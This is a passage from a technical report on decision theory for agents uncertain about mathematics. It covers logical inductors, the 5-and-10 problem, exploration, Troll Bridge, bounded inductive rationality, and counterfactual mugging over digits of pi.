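Even if the market's prices are good enough by the day the agent has to choose a ticket, the agent still needs a rule for turning them into a choice. The obvious rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it, rather than relying on what an action provably leads to. This rule is evidential decision theory, applied by an agent that is unsure about mathematics as well as about the world. If the agent thinks its choice has nothing to do with the digits of pi, it takes ticket 2.

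### Conditioning on an action one won't take

The formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, which here is the agent's own action. A logically omniscient agent that has its own source code assigns probability 0 to every action it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the formula becomes 0/0 for those actions.

A logical inductor may give such an action a small positive probability for a while, so the formula usually has a value, but nothing guarantees that the value is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. If the agent won't take 10 on day 50, adding "the agent takes 10 on day 50" to PA gives an inconsistent theory. Any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion for an inconsistent theory, because once the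 contradiction appears, no plausible world remains in which a trader could keep making a profit.

An agent can still choose badly when possible hardware failure makes it uncertain about its action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the better action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose it must choose between 5 and 10, and repairs cost 8. The agent expects that if it takes 10, it will have been damaged and will end up with 2, so it takes 5. That expectation is accurate, but an undamaged agent that took 10 would keep the full 10.

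Misleading correlations can also arise without any fault. In another of their cases, a program that trades stocks gives a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly, asks it for $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. The researcher explains all this in the request. The program expects to lose $100 million given that it pays and $150 million given that it refuses, so it pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. Averaged over all cases, a program that pays loses $100.2 million, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

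### A trader that never has to pay

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how an agent with a logical inductor could keep taking 5 instead of 10 forever. Each day the agent takes 5 or 10, for a utility of 0.5 or 1. It takes 5 if the market's expected utility is higher given 5 than given 10, and otherwise it takes 10.

Now suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and trades conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out false. The trader can build these from ordinary shares. To bet against a utility of 1 given that the agent takes 10, it sells a share of "the agent takes 10 and gets 1" and spends the proceeds on shares of "the agent takes 10". If the agent takes 5, both sentences are false and the shares are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses.

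The rich trader uses such contracts to hold the expected utility given 5 near 0.5 and the expected utility given 10 near 0. The agent compares the two and takes 5. The first estimate is correct, so the trader loses nothing on it. The second is wrong, but its contracts lapse because the agent didn't take 10. The trader keeps its wealth and repeats this the next day, and nobody else has enough money to move the prices much. Proof-based agents had a similar problem with spurious proofs, but here the false belief survives because the agent never tests it by taking 10.

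A commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that the agent will take each action, so that the market would never rule out any action. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not hurt the rich trader, which loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10. Eisenstat also noted that proofs can solve the agent's problem in this example, if the market gives probability 1 to every provable statement and respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and must generalize from experience.

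*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) raises a more technical objection. In the standard algorithm for logical induction, a trader's budget limits how much it can lose in any plausible world. Once there is a proof that taking 10 pays 10, betting on that payoff can't lose money in any plausible world, so a small trader can bet enough to overwhelm the rich one. The agent then takes 10. The post still tentatively suggests that, with a suitable order of proofs, any logical inductor could end up at either action. The objection seems right about this example, but it doesn't apply when the agent has to act before the payoff is proved.

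### Exploring at random

Garrabrant considers a repair called epsilon-exploration, a version of the chicken rule for probabilities, in which the agent takes every action at least occasionally. If the market gives "the agent takes 5" a probability below some small number ε, such as 1/100, the agent takes 5. If it gives "the agent takes 10" a probability below ε, the agent takes 10. Otherwise the agent compares expected utilities as before.

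The rich trader can no longer hold its position. If it pushes the agent toward 5, the market assigns a high probability to the agent taking 5, and the agent then takes 10. On those days the trader's contracts don't lapse, and it has to pay out on its claim that 10 is worth almost nothing. The trader eventually runs out of money, and the agent ends up taking 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

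The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the agent could tell it would not explore today, it could treat today as a different kind of case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. Basing exploration on the agent's own probabilities prevents this, because the agent then explores only when it was nearly sure it would do something else.

An obvious problem is that some actions are too dangerous to try even one time in a hundred. Garrabrant thinks another problem is more serious. When something in the world is predicting the agent, an action may have different consequences if the agent takes it to explore than if the agent takes it because it looks best.

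Suppose that each day the agent gets

A + 100 × P(A = 5)

points, where A is its action (5 or 10) and P is the market's probability just before the agent acts. (Garrabrant divides this by 1,000 to keep the utilities small.) This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly what the agent knows. With ε at 1/100, an agent that takes 5 on 99 days out of 100 averages about 104 points, and an agent that takes 10 on 99 days out of 100 averages about 11.

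The exploring agent learns to take 10. Each day, it can look up P(A = 5) before acting, and exploring doesn't change that number because the market didn't predict the exploration. So whenever the agent compares the two actions, taking 10 has earned 5 more points. If it starts out almost always taking 5, the rare days when it takes 10 look like improvements, so it switches, and the prediction bonus slowly disappears. A predictor that could foresee exploration would avoid this problem, because exploring into 5 would then earn the bonus.

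The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect the agent's random defections and still cooperates, so the agent gets a high payoff from them. The agent learns to defect, its opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft that happens only as random exploration may go unpredicted or unpunished, so stealing looks profitable to the applicant, even though it wouldn't get the job if it stole regularly.

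Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved a related limit for reinforcement learning agents that estimate the value of each action from the rewards they have received. Such an agent can settle only on a policy that is ratifiable, meaning that every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking 5 in Garrabrant's problem is not ratifiable, because the bonus under that policy is already 100 points and taking 10 instead would add 5 more.

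### Troll Bridge

Exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent act against its own expectations. In Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, a troll punishes an agent for doing so. Crossing a bridge has utility 10 and wading through the stream has utility 0, but if the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10. The problem grew out of the case in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where an action has high utility if PA is consistent and low utility if it isn't.

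Take an agent that assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves and probability 0 only to what PA refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to one of its two actions, it takes that action. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and wades if the two utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. If PA proves only true statements, this never happens, so the agent could cross safely. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

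1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent then gives S probability 1. Unless it gives crossing probability 0, its expected utility given crossing is −10, which is worse than wading.
2. So if the agent crosses, it must have given crossing probability 0.
3. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

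The agent is therefore certain that crossing leads to disaster, so it wades. This choice would be easier to defend in a proof-based agent, which has no way to weigh a small risk, but this agent has probabilities. If it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance to PA being inconsistent and the bridge blowing up, crossing should be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. The argument doesn't use that calculation, and it works equally well if the explosion lowers utility by only a millionth of a unit.

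In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski stresses that the agent refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, could also fail to cross if the troll punished exploration. But if it started out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it would cross, get the reward of 10, and keep crossing.

*Passing Troll Bridge* studies a version of the problem for logical inductors in which crossing has utility 1, crossing as an exploration has utility 0, and staying put has utility 0.5. If the market's probabilities jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably refuses to cross. The standard algorithm seems open to the same failure, because a proof that crossing is bad would let traders bet enormous amounts on that claim. The agent would then refuse to cross, which supplies the step from "there is a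 proof that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" that Löb's theorem needs.

The post's remedy is to cap the number of shares a trader can move at once, based on the least money it could have left. A rich trader then buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps crossing slightly more attractive than staying put. Even if a proof that crossing leads to disaster appeared, the opposing traders couldn't bet enough to outweigh the rich trader, so the agent would still cross and Löb's theorem would not apply. The market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, since some efficient traders can exploit it, but according to the post it keeps every property proved in *Logical Induction*. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal fortunes, on proofs arriving in an unbiased order, and on giving the right trader enough money at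 the start.

Demski finds this kind of escape interesting but unprincipled. Tying the market's prices more closely to proofs improves its beliefs, because looser prices leave free money for other traders, but it makes the agent's decisions worse.

Demski's own proposal separates what the agent expects *if it were to* cross from what it expects *given that* it crosses. If only the first guides its choice, a proof of S need not stop the agent, and step 2 fails. But if nothing constrains the first expectation, the agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book whenever the two differ. So Demski wants them to agree in every real situation without the agent computing one from the other. Suppose both start at 10 for crossing. In the imagined case where PA proves S, the conditional expectation drops to −10 but the other stays at 10, so the agent crosses for a good reason and the bridge holds. The argument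 for S therefore fails, no proof appears, and the two expectations never actually differ. Demski acknowledged not having found a way to build such an agent.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question of what an untaken action would have led to. In each round of a sequence of decisions, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The options it didn't pick have no reward, not even a hypothetical one.

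One of their examples shows why this might be wise. Option 1 pays 1/2. Option 2 pays 1 if the agent's program picks option 1 in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always picked the better option would know its own choice. But whichever option it was going to pick, the other would be worth more, so no such agent can exist.

In each round, the agent also estimates the reward it will get. It compares itself with a set of hypotheses, for instance all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

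- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the hypothesis must have failed. Failing means that its total reward in the tests, minus the total it promised, falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

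The first condition alone is very weak, since an agent could satisfy it by estimating 0 forever. Coverage rules this out, because even modest hypotheses would then predict higher rewards than the agent does, and the actual rewards would match or exceed those predictions.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which pays 0 or 1, or a known amount x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. The known amount always pays what was promised, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict the digits, the tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, which is more than the promised 0.49. The agent's estimates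 must therefore also reach 0.49, and by the same argument 0.499 and so on.

Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn at least the larger of x and one half on average. Without predicting the digits, it can do that only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the known amount when x is above it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The same reasoning applies to a long series of tickets on pairs of zeros. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis that recommends ticket 2 and promises 0.98 will earn more than it promised, so the agent learns to take ticket 2.

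The agent also learns to take 10 over 5. A hypothesis that recommends taking 10 and promises a payoff of 10 passes every test. Unlike the market in Garrabrant's example, the agent can't dismiss this hypothesis without testing it. More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount whenever it is picked, the agent earns at least that much on average. It therefore learns to pick option 1 in the self-referential offer, and to take one box in Newcomb's problem, since every test of one-boxing wins the million.

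That guarantee is less useful against a weak predictor. In Garrabrant's problem, if the predictor doesn't foresee that the agent will test taking 5, the test earns little more than 5 points. A hypothesis that predicted 105 could therefore fail its tests, and the theorem guarantees the agent only 10 points a round.

### How to build such an agent

The agent built by Oesterheld and colleagues holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so even a failed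 one eventually gets another test, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. The same amount isn't enough, at least while the agent faces real choices and estimates less than the maximum reward. If it were, one of the hypotheses would be a program that works out the agent's choice, recommends something else and promises a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, so it would violate coverage.

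A more common standard for learning is to minimize regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned with a better option. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because it can require an agent to earn less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent picks option 1 with probability p. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always picks option 1 earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always picks option 2 earns 1/4 but has no regret, because both options give the same reward when p = 0.

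### Games between two learners

When two such agents repeatedly play a game against each other, each gets on average at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it could guarantee itself with one fixed action. The conditions determine little else about how the agents play. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a "folk theorem" that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to it.

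In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting guarantees at least 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time. In most folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment, but these agents ignore later rounds. They keep cooperating because, in the construction behind the theorem, one player tests hypotheses only in rounds when the other takes the action that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 is therefore always tested against a defector, earns 1, and fails. Garrabrant's exploring agent instead learned that defecting earns more, because its opponent cooperated when it defected at random.

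The theorem also applies to a pair that defects in 99 rounds out of 100 and cooperates in the other, since each player then averages 1.01 per round. It shows that players who are rational in this sense can cooperate, unlike players following some other learning rules, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

### What the theory gives up

The agent aims only at the current round's reward, so it may take an option that gives a high reward now and ruins every later choice. Coverage also requires testing dangerous hypotheses. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent has to act on it at some point, which is a poor policy when a mistake can't be undone.

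The theory also doesn't supply the coherent probabilities of a logical inductor. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors with some pseudorandom exploration, but leave open whether stronger conditions could unify the two theories.

The largest concession is that the theory does not guarantee a good choice in any single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an agent must learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets but "need not bet 50-50 'out-of-the-box'", and that people could not in practice use any theory to work out what odds to accept on a conjecture such as Goldbach's (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). An agent could take ticket 1 in each of the first million rounds and still meet both conditions. Even after that, the theorems permit an occasional wrong ticket forever because they concern averages,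 and they guarantee nothing to someone who will only ever be offered one pair of tickets.

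## Whether to act on a mathematical fact once it is known

In some problems, agents that work out a hard mathematical fact and act on it earn less on average than agents that choose as if they still didn't know it. Knowing the fact ought to help, as it does in a lottery decided by the digits of pi, where an agent that knows the digits can pick the winning ticket. The standard example of a problem where acting on the fact does worse originally used an ordinary coin.

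### Paying on a coin that has already landed

Nesov published a problem called counterfactual mugging in 2009. Omega, who can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, you know all this, and nothing else depends on your answer.

If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, because they start from what you now know. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that looked best beforehand, so an agent that follows it pays. Demski and colleagues describe such an agent as doing what it would have wanted to commit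 to, so it should not need to make actual commitments.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski points out that ignoring what one knows is easier to defend in some problems than in counterfactual mugging. One example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor so simple that the agent can work out the prediction before choosing. An agent that takes one box whatever it works out gets the million itself. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a version of the agent that saw the coin land the other way, and the agent that has to pay no longer believes that version exists. The trade's appeal depends entirely on the agent's prior.

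### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin toss with a logical coin. Omega has found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, which is even, so it asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would pay on an even digit. Nesov thinks one should make the same choice as with the coin toss, even though the digit could never have been different.

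Using a digit's parity instead of a coin toss does make Omega's prediction harder. The 10,001st digit is 5, so Omega has to find out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. Running the agent's program won't show this, because a program that computes the digit will find that it is odd. In Nesov's version, Omega finds the place where the program works out the parity, replaces the result with "even", and runs the edited program. If the edited program refuses to pay, the agent gets nothing. With a real coin, Omega would edit the program's record of the toss in the same way.

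One commenter asked how Omega could work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. No single step in a program contains the fact that 0 is even, and different edits to the program would give different answers, so what the agent "would have done" depends on Omega's method. Nesov replied that this edit is harder to make but no different in kind. The commenter also described a safer version, in which Omega considers what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even. This has a definite answer, since Omega can run the program on that message. But it works only for agents that take Omega's word, because an agent that checks the digit would notice that the message is false.

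### Paperclips and staples

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) adds a second agent. Suppose you care only about how many paperclips exist. Omega has decided what the universe can produce, and who controls it, by the millionth digit of pi:

| Millionth digit | Who has control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | You | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
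| Even | An agent that cares only about staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

You check the digit, and it is odd. The staple maximizer now asks you to give it control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whoever got control would hand it to the other, because that deal gave you a ½ chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a ½ chance of 10¹⁰. But if you hand over control now, you get no paperclips.

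Dai saw a problem whether the staple maximizer is right or wrong. If it is right, you have to honor deals you would have made if you hadn't known certain facts, and it is unclear which facts this covers. You might have to ask what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is wrong, perhaps you should also have refused the deal before you knew the digit, when the deal looked ten billion times better than the alternative.

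### What an ignorant agent would build

In the discussion of Dai's problem, Slepnev argued for paying. The argument uses counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, which Slepnev takes to be equivalent:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed to doing.
2. We can think of a commitment as a program that an agent writes to act as its successor.
3. Suppose an agent that can't compute the millionth digit of pi writes a successor to face the mugging. The successor may compute as much as it likes, and its winnings go to the agent.
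4. The agent has to settle only one thing, which is whether the successor pays if Omega asks.
5. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other.
6. An agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ accepts the bet. It should therefore also pay when it faces the mugging itself, even if it has already computed the digit.

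Nesov first replied that the successor could make its action depend on the digit, since a policy can use facts that become known only later. But Omega asks for money only if the digit has the losing parity, so the digit is the same whenever the successor is asked. Nesov then accepted that there was a single choice to make, and said that the successor should refuse. An agent that sees a coin land learns which of two possible situations it is in, and both still matter to its decision, whereas an agent that computes a digit learns which situation exists at all. On this view, the other situation has no value because it doesn't exist. In the paperclip problem, both agents can know the digit, the staple maximizer has nothing to offer, and you should keep control.

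Dai asked what Nesov would do if Omega explained the setup before he could compute the digit, and offered to replace him with a program that would later hand over control. Accepting seems right, and Dai knew of no decision theory that would justify refusing. Nesov admitted he was confused. Once both agents know the digit, the one in control can get only 10¹⁰ and the other gets nothing, so knowing the digit makes the problem worth less whatever the digit is.

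Slepnev's argument depends mostly on its first step, which not everyone accepts. According to sophisticated choice, a standard theory among philosophers, an agent should take its own later choices into account when it plans. Such an agent foresees that it will refuse to pay Omega, plans on refusing, and refuses. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay by Martín Soto, pointed out that this agent never breaks a plan, so it isn't inconsistent in the usual sense. Dai replied that, given the chance before the toss, it would still turn itself into an agent that pays. Whether this counts against the theory is disputed.

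The successor argument is strongest as advice to someone building an agent. It also suggests an answer to the question about 1 + 1 = 2. One commenter on Dai's problem proposed using only what was known when the agent first committed itself, which for a program is what its programmer knew. Programmers who know the first digit of pi but not the millionth would write a program that pays when the problem is based on the millionth digit but not when it is based on the first. Nobody who writes a program is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2, so no program would have to pay when the problem is based on that. But the program would have to keep paying over the millionth digit even after that digit had become as obvious to it as 1 + 1 = 2.

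### How Omega picks the coin

The agent also has to consider why Omega chose this fact. If Omega picked the digit's position at random, the agent can treat the parity as a coin toss. If Omega searched for a digit with the losing parity, it was never going to pay anyone, and agents that pay lose money. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* made the same point about an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and offers a reward if they are true.

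Slepnev noted that about half of all logical coins land each way, so an agent that always pays does well over many muggings. Nesov objected that this replaces a problem about one digit with a problem about all of them. In the paperclip problem, an agent that keeps control gets everything available each time. The case for handing over control depends on counting other versions of the problem, which aren't part of the story.

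Even with an honest Omega, it is hard to say how ignorant the agent should pretend to be. Demski gives the example of a logical coin that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega gives $100,000 if a certain thousand-digit number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. Paying is a good policy if the probability of "prime" is above 1/1,001. The right answer then changes with each thing the agent knows:

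| What the agent takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 1/2 | Pay |
| How rare primes of this size are | about 1/2,300 | Refuse |
| Also that 2 and 3 don't divide it | about 1/770 | Pay |
| A full test, which it fails | 0 | Refuse |

### Weighing theories that may be inconsistent

Slepnev brought a version of the problem to a MIRI workshop in September 2013 and worked on it there with Paul Christiano. According to Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the agent should pay in a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi but should calculate the digit if someone offers it a plain bet. The notes suggest that the agent could inherit a "logical prior" from makers who couldn't calculate the digit. This prior has to give weight both to PA plus the axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even" and to PA plus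 the axiom that it is odd, although one of these theories is inconsistent.

Two attempts failed. The first adapted the method of building a theory from random axioms, but rejected an axiom only if it led to a *short* proof of a contradiction. Sometimes both an axiom and its negation lead to such proofs, and the procedure cannot continue. The second scored each theory by how many consistency requirements it met, and counted "A implies B" as true if the best-scoring theory containing both A and B scored as well as the best one containing A. This made PA imply both its own consistency and its own inconsistency, because adding either statement to PA produces no contradiction.

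The third attempt samples proofs instead of building theories:

1. Give each theory a weight, such as ½ for the "even" theory and ½ for the "odd" one.
2. Pick a theory at random by weight and then a random proof in it, with short proofs more likely. Discard the proof if it is invalid.
3. For each program B that the agent could run, keep the proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, the payoff is u". The probability of a payoff u is the share of these proofs that end in u.
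4. Run the program with the highest expected payoff.

Whichever theory is inconsistent also proves absurd payoffs. But a proof of a contradiction about the billionth digit normally has to include the calculation of that digit, which makes the proof very long, so the procedure rarely picks it.

Suppose Omega asks the agent for $100 if the billionth digit is even, and gives it $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. If the relevant proofs are about equally short in both theories, a program that pays when asked has an expected payoff of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. A program that calculates the digit and refuses to pay if it is even gets nothing in either theory. So the agent runs the program that pays.

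Now suppose someone offers the agent the wine ticket from the start of the report, but for the billionth digit. The ticket costs 1 unit and wins wine worth 4 if the digit is odd. The programs compare as follows:

| Program | Payoff in the "even" theory | Payoff in the "odd" theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Calculate the digit, buy if it is odd | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

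The proofs for the last row are short because each theory has the parity as an axiom, which quickly implies that a correct calculation will return that parity. The agent therefore runs the third program, which finds the real digit and acts on it. This works because the agent chooses between programs. If it chose directly between "buy" and "refuse", it would buy without calculating anything.

Slepnev named the procedure UDT1.5 to avoid using a whole version number for "something that might turn out to be wrong". The procedure needs a source for the weights on the theories, and the notes claim that it gives the right answers only for "a suitable prior". It also assumes that real consequences have shorter proofs than spurious ones, and the counterexample to that conjecture, described earlier, applies here too.

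A simpler model in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* has a different weakness. The agent searches through short proofs, Omega searches through medium-length ones, and only a long proof can settle the digit. Omega gives the reward if the digit is odd and it has a medium-length proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent adds up the payoffs for the two parities and takes the action with the highest total it can prove. It can prove that paying gives 10,000 − 100 = 9,900, but it can't prove a higher total for refusing. Since Omega can simulate the agent, a proof that a refusing agent pays on an even digit would give Omega a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, and no such proof exists.

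So the agent pays, but it doesn't understand why paying is better, because it can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate. For all it can prove, there is an easy proof that the digit is odd. In that case, Omega could prove any statement that starts with "if the digit is even", so it would also reward agents that refuse. Demski replied that a logical inductor could learn from experience that such digits are hard to calculate.

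### A bit the agent would do better not to use

Logical inductors have their own difficulties with these problems. Garrabrant calls the main one "no updatelessness for computations" and lists it second among the obstacles, after the false beliefs about untaken actions described earlier. In an example of this problem, each day has a random bit, 0 or 1, which the agent learns before it acts. A predictor with far more computing power learns the bit much later, but it knows exactly what the agent would do given either value. The agent takes 5 or 10 points. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that the agent would take 5 if the bit were 0.

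If the reward is 100 points, the best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, which earns an average of ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.5 points. The agent instead learns to take 10 every day, averaging 10 points. When the bit is 0, taking 5 earns it 5 points less than taking 10 and brings no reward that day. When the bit is 1, nothing it does changes what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Random exploration doesn't help, even though this predictor is strong enough to predict it.

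Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still refuse to answer questions about it, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players similarly have to think about how they would have played other hands.

An agent with an ordinary prior could solve the problem by choosing its policy using the beliefs it held before it learned the bit. A logical inductor has no such beliefs to go back to. Benson-Tilsen explains why in *Open problem*, using universal inductors, a variant that doesn't refer to logic. The price of a distant binary digit of pi changes once the traders have calculated the digit, but the market never records the result as a separate observation. So the later market provides no way to work out what its prices would have been if the calculation had come out differently.

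An attempt to base UDT on universal inductors failed for a related reason. According to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, these inductors represent uncertainty about which theory one is in, not about what a computation will output. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) finds an advantage in this. In the limit, a universal inductor gives a high probability to the true value of a distant digit. If Omega gives the reward on that value, being willing to pay looks like a good policy, so the agent adopts it and gets the reward. If Omega asks for money on that value, the agent refuses, so it collects every reward and never pays. But this seems to work only if Omega's prediction leaves the agent's knowledge of the digit intact. An Omega that edits the digit in the agent's program, as in Nesov's version, would find that the edited agent refuses to pay.

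### Choosing a policy early

Benson-Tilsen describes the underlying problem as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the agent knows whether a digit is odd or even, it has to weigh what happens in each case. Once it knows, it ignores the case that has been ruled out. To its earlier self, this looks much like a change of goals, which the earlier self has a reason to prevent.

One response is to choose a policy early and stick to it. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes running a logical inductor for a short time and using its prices to choose a policy for how to use the prices from a much longer run. The short run can't settle a distant digit, so the agent can choose a policy of paying Omega and also of calculating the digit when offered a plain bet. It is hard to decide how long the short run should be. An agent that chooses too soon may choose a terrible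 policy because early prices are unreliable, but if it waits too long, it may already know the digit. The prime number example shows that there may be no natural point in between.

Demski's earlier *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) compares policies by their average reward over all rounds so far instead of their expected reward in the current round. If an agent faces many muggings over different digits, paying has a better average, so the agent pays. In effect, this method uses Slepnev's observation that about half of all logical coins land each way.

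Benson-Tilsen wants more than an early choice that the agent can't revise, because all one can say about such an agent is that it does whatever looked best when it made the choice. The aim is a "thin" logical prior that would give sensible answers about what different policies lead to and let a policy use later calculations. But computing the prior for longer would not add new mathematical facts to it. Some facts could safely be built in from the start, since nobody could use them to mug the agent. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether mathematics alone can identify a good thin prior or whether the choice partly depends on human judgment.

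### When to use what one has learned

An agent that follows UDT can still use evidence. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and gives $100 on tails. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some trial tosses first.

In Version A, Omega considers what you would have done after seeing the same trial tosses. Let p be the probability of heads given those tosses. Paying is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, which is positive if p is below 10/11. If every bias was equally likely at the start, p is (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n trial tosses. So you should pay after nine heads in ten tosses, when p is 10/12, but refuse after ten heads in ten, when p is 11/12.

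In Version B, Omega averages over all the trial results you might have seen. If the coin lands tails, you get the $100 with probability equal to your overall probability of paying. You should now pay even after ten heads in a row. Refusing then would save you $10 if the coin landed heads, but it would lower your chance of the reward whatever the trial results were. The coin is fair on average, so a policy of always paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45.

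So UDT recommends using the trial tosses exactly when Omega's prediction takes them into account. More generally, let φ be a choice of action for one situation, and let o range over the things the agent might observe. The expected utility of φ is

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the observations, or on the payoffs after observations other than the one it concerns, only one term in the sum changes. The agent can then maximize that term, as an agent that updates would. It has a reason to act differently only if its choice in one situation affects what happens in others.

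Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its calculations the same way. It would start from the poor early beliefs of something like a logical inductor but act on whatever it worked out later, unless it had a good reason not to. Demski and Soto had earlier built a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues don't consider it very good.

### Treating prices as observations

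This plan needs something to count as an observation when an agent has only been thinking. Demski and colleagues use the agent's full list of prices, so a policy gives an action for every list the agent might have. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence that states a whole future price list is far longer than any of them. So the agent has no meaningful probability for the list it is supposed to observe.

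Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution, Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. It keeps the prices of the shorter sentences, apart from some rounding, and assigns new prices to the very long ones. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible price lists for each day. Two of the rules are:

- Given that tomorrow's price list is Q, the probability of any sentence is its price in Q.
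- Today's price of a sentence is the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by today's probability of each list.

Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents today, and tomorrow's price list will be one of two, the first pricing it at 90 cents and the second at 10. The first list must have a probability of ¼, because ¼ × 90 + ¾ × 10 = 30. If the first list turns out to be the real one, the price rises to 90 cents, just as if the agent had updated on an ordinary observation. These probabilities give the agent earlier beliefs from which it can choose a policy for every list.

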